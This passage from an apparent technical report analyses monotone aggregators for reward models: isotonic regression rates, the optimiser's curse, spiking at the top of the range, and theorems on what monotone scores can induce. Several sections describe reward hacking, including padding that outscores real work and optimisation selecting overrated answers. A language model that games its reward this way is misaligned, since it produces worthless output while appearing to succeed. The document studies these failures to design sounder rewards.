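| 5 | 6.25% | 0.16 | 0.025 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1,024 times |

For comparison, an aggregator that gives every answer a score of 0 has an error of at most 1 in this setting, and the mean of all ratings estimates a flat truth with an error of 0.0001. The worst-case upper bound for grids contains a factor of (log n)⁴, which is about 7,200 at this sample size and makes the bound too large to guarantee anything, so the table shows only how the exponents behave.

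The slow rate comes from large sets of mutually incomparable answers. With four features scored from 0 to 9 and one rated answer for each of the 10,000 combinations, 670 answers have levels that add up to 18. No two of these are comparable, because with a fixed total, one feature can rise only if another falls. If true quality is 1 for every answer with a higher total and −1 for every answer with a lower total, each of the 670 can have any quality between −1 and 1 without breaking monotonicity. The only information about where its quality lies in that range is its own noisy rating. The lower bound of Han and colleagues implies that every method has an average squared error of at least (8/27) × 0.067, or about 0.02, for some assignment of qualities to these answers. On larger grids, the share of answers in such a set is proportional to n^(−1/d), which explains the rate.

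In this worst case, the errors occur in comparisons where each answer is better on a different feature, such as when one is more correct and the other has more citations. The first section's reward model went wrong on the same kind of comparison.

Isotonic regression also does poorly when true quality is constant, for the same reason. The fit can raise the answers in the layer that happened to get high ratings and lower those that got low ones, which produces apparent structure from pure noise. Irrelevant features do similar harm. If quality depends on only one of ten features, isotonic regression on all ten still has a convergence rate of n^(−1/5), or 0.16 at 10,000 ratings, compared with 0.0022 for regression on the one feature that matters. Adding weak proxy features to a reward model can therefore make its aggregator less accurate.

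For yes/no criteria, *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) replaces the limit on the number of features with a limit on total influence, which measures how much flipping each criterion in turn changes the score. A function with low total influence may depend slightly on every criterion, but it is close to one that depends on only a few. This limit still controls how hard the function is to learn when there are far more than log n criteria.

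### Three ways to learn faster

One remedy keeps the assumption of monotonicity and changes the estimator. The min-max formula from the previous section has a general version, in which the fitted value at x is

max over upper sets U of [ min over lower sets L of average rating in U ∩ L ]

where both sets must contain x. An upper set contains everything above each of its members, and a lower set everything below. With one feature, the intersection is just a run of neighbouring answers. With several, its edges can be irregular staircases, and there are so many possible shapes that some will enclose unusually high or low noise. Deng and Zhang (2018), in *Isotonic Regression in Multi-Dimensional Spaces and Graphs*, allow only boxes:

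max over u ≤ x of [ min over v ≥ x of average rating in the box from u to v ]

Taking the minimum and maximum in the opposite order gives a second estimator. With one feature, the two estimators agree at every rated answer, but with more features they can differ. In Deng and Zhang's example on a four-by-two grid, the estimators give 0.4 and 0.725 for the same answer. The average of the two is also monotone, and Deng and Zhang suggest using it in practice.

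Block estimators still have a worst-case rate of n^(−1/d), since no method can improve on it. If the true function is constant on each of K boxes, however, their error shrinks like (K/n)(log(n/K))^d, which is close to the 1/n of a simple average. They also come within logarithmic factors of the accuracy possible when the relevant features are known in advance. The logarithms again delay the benefit, and with five features and a constant true function, the block estimator's bound falls below n^(−2/5) only at around a trillion ratings, ignoring constants. In Deng and Zhang's simulations, block estimators nevertheless outperform isotonic regression. If the true function is not monotone, Deng and Zhang's bounds apply to the block estimator's distance from what it would produce with noiseless ratings, whereas isotonic regression approaches the closest monotone function.

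A second remedy is to assume that the score is a sum of one-feature curves,

g(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d)

where each curve never falls. Least squares then regains the one-feature rate of n^(−2/3), with a constant that depends on d. Weighted sums and rubric totals are special cases. The assumption rules out interactions, so a citation must add as much to a wrong answer as to a right one. If people value citations only in correct answers, an additive aggregator misjudges them however many ratings it gets.

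Fang, Guntuboyina and Sen (2019), in *Multivariate extensions of isotonic regression and total variation denoising via entire monotonicity*, allow interactions but restrict their direction. With two features, an entirely monotone function is monotone in the usual sense and also satisfies

g(b₁, b₂) − g(a₁, b₂) − g(b₁, a₂) + g(a₁, a₂) ≥ 0

whenever a₁ ≤ b₁ and a₂ ≤ b₂. In other words, the gain from raising one feature never shrinks when the other is higher. With more features, similar conditions apply to every group of them. The smaller of two features meets the condition, since neither is worth much without the other. The larger of the two does not. If both start at 0, raising either one to 1 gives a score of 1, and raising the other as well adds nothing, so the expression equals 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

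The fit is a sum of steps with non-negative weights, where each step adds points once all features have reached certain thresholds. Non-negative least squares finds the weights. On an evenly spaced grid, the error is at most a constant times

n^(−2/3) · (log en)^((2d−1)/3)

so the number of features affects only the logarithm. At 10,000 ratings, though, the logarithmic factor is about 10 for two features and over 1,000 for five. Fang and colleagues prove that no estimator can entirely avoid this dependence on d. The assumption also excludes overlapping criteria. If "cites a source" and "gives evidence" reward much the same thing, meeting the second adds less once an answer meets the first, and an entirely monotone aggregator cannot represent this.

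### Isotonic regression pulled towards a weighted sum

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies how people combine criteria into an overall judgement. In the data, each evaluator scores an item on several criteria and also gives an overall score. Kitch and Shah estimate the function that maps the criterion scores to the overall score, which this report calls the aggregator, and assume only that it is monotone.

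Their negative results concern the simpler models that researchers usually fit. Suppose an answer gets 1 to 3 points each for correctness and clarity, in that order, and people rank (1, 2) above (2, 1), (2, 3) above (3, 2), and (3, 1) above (1, 3). A monotone function can produce this ranking, but an additive score cannot, because adding the inequalities for the first two preferences and cancelling terms implies that (1, 3) beats (3, 1). Kitch and Shah prove that, for some monotone functions, every additive model misorders or ties at least a fixed fraction of all pairs. This remains true if the model also applies an increasing transformation to the total.

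A companion result also allows products of criteria and shows that the squared error still has a floor that no amount of data can lower. Kitch and Shah describe this error as as bad as random guessing up to a constant factor, but the constant in their proof is small. When the number of levels is a multiple of four, the floor is 1/4,608, which is a typical error of about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error may be much larger for some functions, but the proof does not show this.

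They also show that regression weights can misrepresent what people value, even without noise. Suppose an answer earns 1 point if it meets both of two criteria and 0 otherwise. The data contain one answer that meets both, three that meet only the first, and one that meets only the second. Least squares without an intercept then gives the first criterion a weight of 1/7 and the second a weight of 3/7, although the two matter equally. The difference comes entirely from which answers are in the data.

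Their algorithm combines isotonic regression with a linear fit. It chooses a monotone function f and a weighted sum ℓ with non-negative weights to minimise

average of (f(x) − y)² over the ratings + λ · average of (f(x) − ℓ(x))² over the distinct feature vectors

With λ = 0 this is isotonic regression, and with λ = ∞ it is a linear fit. The algorithm tries 20 values of λ on three quarters of the data, keeps the one with the lowest error on the remaining quarter, and refits on all the data. For a combination of scores not in the data, it predicts the midpoint of the range that monotonicity allows, unless it selected λ = ∞, in which case it uses the linear fit's prediction.

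Kitch and Shah prove two guarantees for the version without the final refit. If the true function is linear, the worst-case error is at most that of non-negative linear regression times a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of λ values. For any monotone true function, the error shrinks like n^(−1/d) times a power of log n, provided every combination of scores has some chance of appearing. That power is 21.5 for six criteria, so the second guarantee shows that the error eventually approaches zero but gives no useful error bound for real datasets.

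The simulations used two criteria with five levels each. When the true relationship between the criteria and the overall score was linear, the algorithm and linear regression had similar errors, even with 50 ratings. When the overall score depended on the weaker of the two criteria, linear regression had 1.2 times the algorithm's error at 50 ratings and more than 13 times at 1,000.

For real data, Kitch and Shah used Tripadvisor hotel reviews with ratings on six criteria, such as cleanliness and service, and an overall rating from one to five stars. On the 2019 reviews, the algorithm reduced squared prediction error from 0.245 to 0.217. Much of the remaining error is disagreement between guests, which no function of the six criteria can predict, so they subtracted the lowest error that any monotone function could achieve on the test reviews. The remainder fell from 0.041 to 0.013, a reduction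 of 69%, and on three other sets of reviews it fell by 54% to 61%. The subtracted error comes from a function fitted to the test reviews themselves, including some of their noise. This inflates both remainders by the same amount, so the percentages probably understate the gain.

These data suit the method well. Six criteria with five levels allow 15,625 combinations, and the 332,349 reviews from 2019 average about 21 per combination. With ten continuous features, hardly any two answers would share a combination. A monotone neural network did almost as well as the algorithm, with remainders of 0.013 to 0.015 compared with 0.011 to 0.014, so most of the improvement comes from dropping linearity. The comparisons show how much worse a weighted sum does, but not whether monotonicity itself helps, because none of them includes a flexible model without the constraint.

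The peer-review results are more mixed. For the machine-learning conference ICLR from 2023 to 2025, the remainder fell by 50% to 82%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. In a smaller set of 3,850 evaluations of robotics designs, the two methods had the same prediction error. The 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026 gave clearer evidence against a weighted sum. The algorithm chose λ = 0, and the linear fit had a higher error than the fit at any other value of λ tried. One more point on a criterion raised the overall score by about 0.4 when the other criteria had scores of 1 or 2, but by about 1.2 when they had scores of 3 or 4. Entire monotonicity permits this kind of interaction, which an additive model excludes.

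Reviewers also differ in how they combine criteria. On a scale from 0 to 10, a typical ICLR 2026 reviewer's overall score differed by 0.8 points from the shared function's output for the same criterion scores. A reward model trained on many people's ratings likewise learns an average aggregator that may fit no individual well. An AI judge makes the ratings more uniform but may change the aggregator. Kitch and Shah fitted separate functions to human, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B reviews of the same ICLR 2024 papers. GPT-4o was much more consistent than the human reviewers, and its function typically differed from theirs by about 1 point on a scale from 1 to 10. Llama was only slightly more consistent than the humans, and its function differed from theirs by about 2.3 points.

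### Making large models monotone

Isotonic regression stores a fitted value for every rated answer. Neural networks need other ways to enforce the constraint. Some methods guarantee monotonicity for all inputs, while others only encourage it at some of them.

The simplest way to guarantee that a network is monotone everywhere is to make every weight non-negative and use units whose output rises with their input. If those units are ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, the network is convex and cannot express diminishing returns. Units that level off do not have this limitation.

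*Isotonic Layer* (Cheng and Tao, 2026) describes a single-input version that LinkedIn uses in its recommendation system. The layer divides the range of an existing score into about 500 narrow buckets and learns a weight for each, with negative weights set to zero. Its output is the sum of the weights of the buckets below the score, so it can never fall as the score rises. The weights can depend on context, such as the type of device, which gives each context its own rising curve. In production tests at LinkedIn, the layer improved accuracy and the consistency of rankings. Within one context, though, it only rescales the score and cannot reverse the order of two items.

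Min-max networks also guarantee monotonicity everywhere. They compute weighted sums with non-negative weights, take the maximum within each group of sums, and then take the minimum across groups. Lattices store learned values at the points of a grid and interpolate between them. The function is monotone everywhere if these values never decrease as any feature increases. With two grid points per feature, ten features require 1,024 values, so deep lattice networks combine smaller lattices with one-feature curves.

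In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) train an ordinary ReLU network, without restricting its structure, and correct its output at prediction time. For an input x, an automated solver searches all inputs that are no higher than x on the monotone features and equal to x on the rest. If the network gives any of them a higher score than x, the method returns the highest such score. Sivaraman and colleagues prove that the resulting function, called the upper envelope, is monotone everywhere in the permitted range of inputs. The lower envelope takes the lowest score among inputs at or above x.

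For the previous section's ratings 1, 3, 4, 2, 0, the upper envelope is 1, 3, 4, 4, 4 and the lower envelope is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. In a reward model, an upper envelope copies a mistaken peak to every answer above it, which creates more overrated answers for optimisation to find. A lower envelope removes the peak, but a single mistaken dip lowers the score of every answer below it.

On four small datasets, the envelopes were about as accurate as the original networks. The correction took a few seconds per prediction on the dataset where Sivaraman and colleagues timed it, and it took longer for larger networks. That delay may be acceptable for a small aggregator, but it would be a serious obstacle for a reward model that scores millions of answers or for a constraint on the whole language model.

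Sivaraman and colleagues also use violations during training. The solver finds inputs where the network breaks monotonicity, and they add these to the training data with corrected labels and continue training. This reduced the number of violations on test data by 62% on average, and on housing data it lowered squared error from 14.4 to 11.7. This training does not guarantee monotonicity, so they combine it with the envelope.

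Penalties do not guarantee monotonicity either. Some methods sample pairs of inputs whose scores should be in a known order and add a penalty to the training objective when the network reverses that order. Others penalise negative slopes at individual points. Both are easy to add to a large network, but they encourage monotonicity only at and around the sampled points. A language model trained against the reward can produce answers with combinations of features that are rare in the reward model's training data, and a penalty gives little assurance that the scores of such answers still rise when they should.

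## Why average accuracy says little about the highest-scoring answer

The error bounds in the last two sections are for the average error over the answers that people rated, so a few answers that the reward model badly misjudges hardly affect them. Optimisation selects for the highest-scoring answers, which are more likely than others to be overrated.

Suppose that true quality lies between 0 and 1, and that a reward model scores 99.9% of a language model's answers exactly right. The other 0.1% have a quality of 0 but get a score of 2. The average squared error is only 0.004, yet the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is worthless 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of them is overrated. Reinforcement learning can do more damage. The solution of the KL-penalised objective from the first section multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(x)/τ) and rescales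 the results to add up to one. With τ = 0.1, the worthless answers then make up at least 95% of the trained model's output.

The same problem arises with simulators used to train AI agents before they act in the real world. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one step that an agent learns to repeat. They therefore fit the simulator to reduce its error on the agent behaviour whose value it estimates least accurately. They describe reward hacking as a parallel case. Least-squares regression, by contrast, gives every rated answer equal weight.

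### The optimiser's curse

The highest-scoring answer tends to be overrated even when each answer's score is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when decision-makers estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, that option turns out worse than its estimate on average. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option, whose overestimate is zero on average.

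With three equally good options and independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, the expected overestimate is 0.85σ. With ten options it is 1.54σ, and with a hundred about 2.5σ. Real differences between the options reduce it. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, give the figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the gaps are σ, the overestimate is 0.54σ and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are 3σ, the figures are 0.07σ and 98%. (The original paper had 0.22σ in place of 0.54σ because of an error in the simulation.)

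Errors shared across answers inflate the highest score less, on average, than independent errors do. Suppose a reward model is equally likely to overrate or underrate each of two equally good answers by one point. If the errors are independent, the higher-scoring answer is overrated 75% of the time, and its score is half a point too high on average. If the model always makes the same error on both answers, the average overestimate is zero.

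Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It treats each estimate as noisy evidence and pulls it towards what one would expect before seeing it. If true quality has mean μ and variance s² among the candidate answers, and both quality and error are normal, the adjusted score is

μ + [s²/(s² + σ²)] · (score − μ)

This adjustment removes the expected disappointment if the assumed distributions are right, though Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker would get them. When σ is the same for every answer, the adjustment preserves their order, so best-of-n selects the same answer as before. It can change the winner only if some scores are less certain than others, because less certain scores move further towards the mean.

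### A spike at the top of the range

Isotonic regression has a curse of its own, which arises during fitting, before anyone selects an answer. Let n again be the number of rated answers. For the answer with the highest feature value, the min-max formula reduces to

θ̂ₙ = max over u ≤ n of average(yᵤ, …, yₙ)

The fitted score of the highest-scoring answer is the largest of n averages, which cover the last rating, the last two, the last three and so on. If the last rating is too high by chance, the fitted score therefore keeps the full error, but if it is too low, averaging it with earlier ratings reduces the error.

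Suppose five answers of increasing length all have a true quality of 2, and their ratings are 3, 1, 2, 1, 3. The averages of the last one to five ratings are 3, 2, 2, 1.75 and 2. The largest of these, 3, is the fitted value for the longest answer, and the other four answers are fitted at 1.75. If the last two ratings are swapped, so that the longest answer is rated 1, the averages become 1, 2, 2, 1.75 and 2, and the fitted curve equals the true quality of 2 throughout. The longest answer's fitted value is therefore one point too high when its rating is one point too high, but correct when its rating is one point too low.

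Statisticians call this the spiking problem, and more data does not remove it. Wu (2016) explains why in *Penalized Isotonic Regression and an Application in Survey Sampling*. The top estimate is never below the last rating, so with normal noise it exceeds the truth by more than σ at least 15.9% of the time, whatever n is. When the truth is flat, the expected excess grows with n, from 0.28σ for two ratings to 0.39σ for three, and approaches about 0.61σ. The limit is the same for any rising truth that is continuous at the top, because the last few answers then have nearly equal quality. Dai, Song and colleagues (2019) prove in *The bias of isotonic regression* that the bias away from the ends shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), up to logarithms, and as fast as n^(−2/3) for sufficiently smooth truths.

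The average error can be small even when the error at the top answer is large. With a flat truth and 1,000 ratings, the average squared error is 0.0075σ², but the squared error at the top answer is about 0.65σ², nearly 90 times as much. Measures that give large errors more weight do reflect the error at the top. Guntuboyina and Sen compare isotonic regression on n ratings with an oracle that knows where the m flat pieces of the truth lie. If the pieces have similar lengths and we average the p-th power of the error, with p above 2, the oracle's error is of order (m/n)^(p/2), while isotonic regression can do no better than m/n in the worst case. For a flat truth, p = 4 and 10,000 ratings, the oracle's error is 10⁻⁸ and isotonic regression's is 10⁻⁴, ignoring constants.

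In *Spiking problem in monotone regression*, Pal (2008) restores consistency at an end-point by adding a penalty to the sum of squares. Wu, whose work appeared in shorter form with Mary Meyer and Jean Opsomer in 2015, treats both ends at once by penalising the total rise of the fitted curve, λ(θ̂ₙ − θ̂₁). This penalty has the same effect as raising the first rating by λ/2 and lowering the last by λ/2 before running ordinary isotonic regression. In the example, λ = 2 changes the ratings to 4, 1, 2, 1, 2, and the fitted value is 2 at every point.

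The penalised fit converges to the truth at both ends if λ grows like n^α for any α between 0 and 1. The best α is 1/3 if the true curve is still rising at the end and 1/2 if it is flat there, but the designer has to choose λ without knowing which applies. A higher α may be sensible for a reward model, because if the curve is still rising at the top and α is above 1/3, the estimate there still converges but falls below the truth with a probability that approaches one. Another remedy, in *Isotonic Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019), is to read the fitted curve inside the range, at a distance of n^(−1/3) from the end when the range has length 1. With 1,000 ratings, that distance is a tenth of the range. Discouraging declines instead of forbidding them does not remove the spike, and *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* (2019) corrects that kind of fit by shifting the first and last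 ratings in the same way.

Spikes are a problem mainly for continuous features. If a hundred rated answers share the top level of a rubric criterion, isotonic regression averages their ratings, which reduces the noise from σ to σ/10.

With several features, however, many answers are undominated, as the top one is, and Wu notes that estimates are too high at all of them. The general max-min formula never puts the fitted value of an undominated answer below its own rating, so the 15.9% figure applies to each. Among 10,000 answers with ten independent continuous features, about 4,900 are undominated. Wu's extension of the penalty to a two-feature grid lowers only the rating in the top corner.

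### Above the highest rated answer

Optimisation can also produce answers whose features lie outside the range that people rated. Suppose the rated answers have up to 12 citations, the fitted reward at 12 is 9 points, and the language model learns to write answers with 40. Monotonicity requires the reward at 40 to be at least 9 but sets no upper limit. The data don't set one either. Guntuboyina and Sen explain that any monotone function that agrees with the fitted values at the data points is a least-squares estimate, so extending the curve as a flat line is a convention.

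Other monotone aggregators extrapolate differently. A weighted sum that gives 0.75 points per citation also gives 12 citations 9 points, but it gives 40 citations 30 points. A single-feature network with non-negative weights and ReLU units is convex, so it rises at least as steeply beyond the data as it does anywhere within the data. A network whose units level off eventually flattens out, at a point that depends on training. All of these satisfy the constraint but give a language model very different incentives to add citations.

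The lower limit can also do harm. A cautious designer might want to give an unfamiliar answer with 40 citations fewer than 9 points because nobody has rated anything like it, and the monotonicity constraint prevents this. The lower score would be a mistake if quality really never falls as citations increase, but that assumption is least certain where there are no ratings.

A concavity constraint supplies the missing upper limit. If the reward has diminishing returns, its slope beyond the data cannot exceed its slope between the last two rated points, a and b, so for any feature value z above b

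g(b) ≤ g(z) ≤ g(b) + (z − b) · [g(b) − g(a)]/(b − a)

If the reward is 8 at 8 citations and 9 at 12, the last slope is 0.25 per citation, and the reward at 40 citations lies between 9 and 16. The upper limit still rises with z, so a very large number of citations could earn a very large reward. The definition of k-monotonicity in the second section prevents this with a ceiling B.

Requiring diminishing returns also removes the upward spike. For the ratings 3, 1, 2, 1, 3, the closest curve that is both rising and concave is 2 throughout, because a jump at the end would make the last slope steeper than earlier ones. If the fit is accurate away from the ends, its last slope can be no steeper than earlier slopes, which the data determine well. *On Univariate Convex Regression* (2016) proves that convex least squares is inconsistent at a steep end of the range, where the fitted slope can become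 arbitrarily large. By symmetry, a rising concave fit can be too low and too steep at the lowest feature values. Errors there matter less when optimising for high scores, although they may exaggerate the reward for the first small improvements.

Monotonicity caps an answer's score only if some rated answer is at least as good on every feature. With many features, an answer can lack a cap without being extreme on any of them. For example, with ten independent continuous features and 10,000 rated answers, about half of new answers drawn from the same distribution have no cap.

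### Flat tops

A reward curve that is flat at the top removes the incentive to push a feature further. If the reward levels off at three citations, a fourth adds no reward, whatever its true effect, just as extra padding added none on the plateau in the second section.

When answers tie on a capped feature, the outcome depends on the rest of the score. If their total scores are exactly equal, best-of-n with random tie-breaking picks each tied answer equally often, and KL-penalised training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Both methods keep the tied answers in the proportions they had in the original model's output, which limits the drift towards padding. But reward models usually have other features, so capping one can redirect optimisation to a worse one. Once most answers have three citations, length or noise in another feature determines which answer scores highest, even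 if the differences are tiny, and the optimiser's curse applies to those differences.

Plateaus also slow learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, the variance of the reward among the answers a language model gives to the same prompt. When it is low, the gradient of the training objective is close to zero, and so are its higher derivatives, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

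(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Suppose an answer earns a reward of one if it has at least three citations and zero otherwise. If half of the answers qualify at the start, the reward variance is 0.25. If 99% qualify, the variance is 0.0099, and the minimum time is about 2.9 times as long, other things being equal. The theorem holds for the average of any bounded reward function, including true quality. Applying it to the negative of true quality gives a minimum time for quality to fall, so a plateau delays declines in quality as well as improvements.

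Learning can be slow even when a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, because it may give nearly equal scores to all the likely ones. For a simplified language model that stores a separate parameter for each answer, Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise true quality. They also prove that, in the same setting, training can be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest. In best-of-n selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the ranking matters.

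Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, for the gold score. They shrank the differences between gold scores without changing the rankings, which gave a reward model with 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the gold score significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy, though the comparison included only a handful of reward models. For roughly the first two passes, training on an imperfect reward model even raised the gold score more than training on the gold score itself. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models, and they warn that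 it may fall. They also found that accurate reward models typically reached a given gold score with less KL divergence. A designer who flattens a reward to prevent over-optimisation should therefore expect slower progress, and may be tempted to train for longer or weaken the KL penalty.

### Fitting the reward where training will lead

One could measure a reward model's average error over the answers that the trained language model will give, instead of over the original answers. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) analyses this in a simplified setting. An answer is a list of independent standard normal numbers, and its true quality is a polynomial function, bounded above, of a single weighted sum of them (a single-index model). The reward model is a two-layer network that has to learn both the weighted sum and the polynomial. The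 trained language model is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with temperature τ, where a lower τ means harder optimisation.

Training weights each answer in proportion to exp(rating/τ), where τ is a temperature, so highly rated answers count more. Higuchi and colleagues use a separate temperature for the first layer. They prove that a constant fraction of the network's units learn the right weighted sum if this temperature is above a fixed threshold, which does not grow with the number of inputs. They interpret the threshold as a guard against concentrating too early on a few misleading, highly rated answers. The temperature can come down once the units have learned the weighted sum.

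With the first layer fixed, they bound the loss of true quality that results from errors in the fitted reward:

loss ≤ (2M/τ) · D · (prediction error under the weighted data)

Here M is the largest absolute value of true quality in the region considered. D measures how poorly the weighted data cover the answers that lie between the outputs of the ideal trained model and the actual one. Adding a constant to all scores does not change the prediction error.

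Hard optimisation makes these bounds much worse. If the polynomial has an ordinary quadratic peak, the part of the bound that comes from limited data is proportional to τ^(−11/8) · T^(−1/4), where T is the number of ratings used for the second layer. Halving τ then requires about 45 times as many ratings to keep that part constant, even if D stays the same. In practice, the weights may have to come from an earlier, imperfect reward model instead of from the ratings. The general bound is then proportional to τ^(−1−q/4) · T^(−1/4), where q is the number of dimensions spanned by the true weighted sum and those in the network. For q = 4, halving τ requires 256 times as many ratings. More ratings are needed in this case because an imperfect reward model can concentrate the weights on a small set of answers that it happens to score highly.

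Higuchi and colleagues conclude that the amount of data and the network size limit the set of permitted temperatures, and that relying on an earlier reward model shrinks this set. Their results are upper bounds on the loss, so they don't prove that true quality falls when the temperature τ is too low. The results also require normally distributed inputs and exclude answers far from the origin.

The network in this analysis has no monotonicity constraint, and adding one would conflict with the assumptions about true quality. Quality is assumed to be a non-constant polynomial in a weighted sum and to be bounded above, so it falls without limit as the sum moves far enough in either direction. Optimising a monotone reward that is still rising at the quality peak would move the language model past the peak, and lowering τ would move it further. Reweighting the ratings could not remove that error,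 because a monotone function cannot rise before the peak and fall after it.

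## Theorems about optimising a monotone proxy

A monotone reward would be open to gaming even if estimation were perfect. Suppose the extractor measures every feature correctly, true quality is monotone in those features, and the designer can choose any monotone aggregator. The only guarantee from optimising the reward then concerns dominance.

### The dominance guarantee

Because true quality is monotone in the features, an output that dominates another is at least as good. Every strictly increasing aggregator also gives the dominating output a higher score. No available output can therefore dominate the highest-scoring one, because it would have scored higher. This holds however strongly the score is optimised.

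The guarantee is weaker if the aggregator has plateaus. If the reward levels off at three citations, an answer with three citations scores the same as an otherwise identical answer with six, so a dominated answer can tie for first place.

The guarantee also doesn't constrain how the reward trades off one feature against another. In the first section, neither the correct answer nor the overcited one dominated the other, so a monotone reward could rank either first.

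Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) write in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that designers usually set these rates by guessing a weight for each objective, training the system, and adjusting the weights until its behaviour is acceptable. Good weights are hard to guess because doubling the weight on an objective need not double how much of it the system delivers. In one case they describe, engineers trained a wet clutch controller on a single reward that combined fast engagement and low torque loss, and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining the two objectives and found better controllers.

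### Real work and padding

A monotone reward can completely reverse the true ranking if it gives real work and padding the wrong relative weights. Suppose a writer splits ten units of effort between real work q and padding p. True quality is q − p, but the reward model measures only m = q + 2p. Since q + p = 10, m equals 10 + p, so every strictly increasing function of m is highest at p = 10, where m is 20 and true quality is −10. If the writer spent all ten units on real work, m would be 10 and true quality would be 10.

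The dominance guarantee fails here because quality is not monotone in m, but ratings may not reveal this. If every writer in the training data put a fifth of their effort into padding, a total effort of e would give m = 1.2e and a quality of 0.6e. Quality would then equal m/2, and isotonic regression would fit the data perfectly. At m = 20 the fitted curve predicts a quality of 10, but a writer who reaches m = 20 by padding alone produces a quality of −10, which is a causal Goodhart failure.

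*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) notes that the number of books in the parents' home predicts success at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can fill an attic with unread ones. The paper models this as a game in which the school publishes its rule and applicants then change their features at a cost. Admission is worth 2 in the paper's units, so an applicant makes a change only if it costs less than that. If a book costs 0.02, families will buy up to about a hundred, and a school that wants families with more than 50 books can set its threshold at 150. The rule is still monotone and admits the right families, though many of them buy books only to qualify. This remedy depends on gaming having a known cost, and no threshold would separate the families if books were free.

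The other obvious remedy is to measure q as well. With weights a on m and b on q, the reward is

a(q + 2p) + bq = (a + b)q + 2ap

The writer puts all ten units into real work only if b is greater than a. If b is smaller, the writer still puts them all into padding. The ratings above don't determine which weight is larger, because m and q rise in step when the share of padding is constant. Any weights with 1.2a + 0.8b = 0.6 fit the data perfectly. Requiring non-negative weights still allows any a from 0 to 0.5, and the writer chooses real work only if a is below 0.3.

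### What a monotone rule can induce

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study an agent that divides a budget of effort among several actions to maximise a score computed from features. Each feature is an increasing function, with constant or diminishing returns, of a weighted sum of the efforts, and no action lowers any feature. They prove that, in this setting, if some monotone scoring rule makes a given division of effort optimal, then so does some weighted sum of the features with non-negative weights, so a more flexible monotone rule cannot succeed where every such weighted sum fails.

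The proof considers the least effort on other actions that would match or exceed the effect of one unit of a given action on every feature. If this minimum is less than one unit, the agent can switch to those actions, keep every feature at least as high, and use the leftover effort to raise the score further, so no monotone rule can induce the original action. If the minimum is one unit or more, the duality theorem of linear programming gives weights that induce it.

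In their classroom example, a unit of effort spent studying adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework. A unit spent cheating adds 3 points to the test, and a unit spent copying adds 3 to the homework. Matching the points from a unit of studying takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying. That is more than one unit in total, so the teacher can induce studying. If points convert directly into marks, any weight on the test between a third and two thirds of the grade works. At equal weights, a unit of studying adds 2 marks, while a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If cheating and copying added 5 points each, 2/5 of a unit of each would match a unit of studying. That is only 4/5 of a unit in total, so no monotone grading scheme would make students study.

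The same test explains the padding example. Half a unit of padding matches a unit of real work on m, so no monotone rule based on m alone can induce real work. Padding adds nothing to the second feature, q, so it cannot replace real work once q is measured. Kitch and Shah found that flexible monotone aggregators predict overall ratings better than weighted sums do. Under this theorem's conditions, that extra accuracy does not enlarge the set of behaviours a reward can induce.

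Those conditions exclude several common cases. One condition requires that, at every point, raising some feature strictly raises the score, which rules out a score with a ceiling. In the padding example, capping the reward at m = 10 makes every full use of the budget tie. Ten units of real work then become one of the best choices, which cannot happen with any strictly increasing reward of m. But ten units of padding are equally good, and so are five units of padding with the rest of the budget unused.

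Best-of-n sampling also falls outside the theorem, because it chooses among finished answers and cannot blend them. Suppose three drawn answers have the feature values (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Multiplying the two features selects the balanced answer. No weighted sum with weights a and b can select it, because it scores 4(a + b) and the better of the other two scores at least 5(a + b). A flexible aggregator can therefore change which answer best-of-n selects.

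The theorem also concerns one agent whose options the designer knows. A language model faces many kinds of question, and gaming may be cheap on different features for each. Suppose that on one kind of question a unit of real work gives features (2, 0) and a unit of gaming gives (0, 3), while on another kind real work gives (0, 2) and gaming gives (3, 0). A strictly increasing reward that favoured real work on both would need

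g(2, 0) ≥ g(0, 3) > g(0, 2) ≥ g(3, 0) > g(2, 0)

which is impossible. The designer would have to use a different aggregator for each kind of question. Even for one agent, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that finding the best behaviour that a rule can induce is computationally hard in general, although it is tractable when the designer wants to allow only a few actions.

### Omitted qualities

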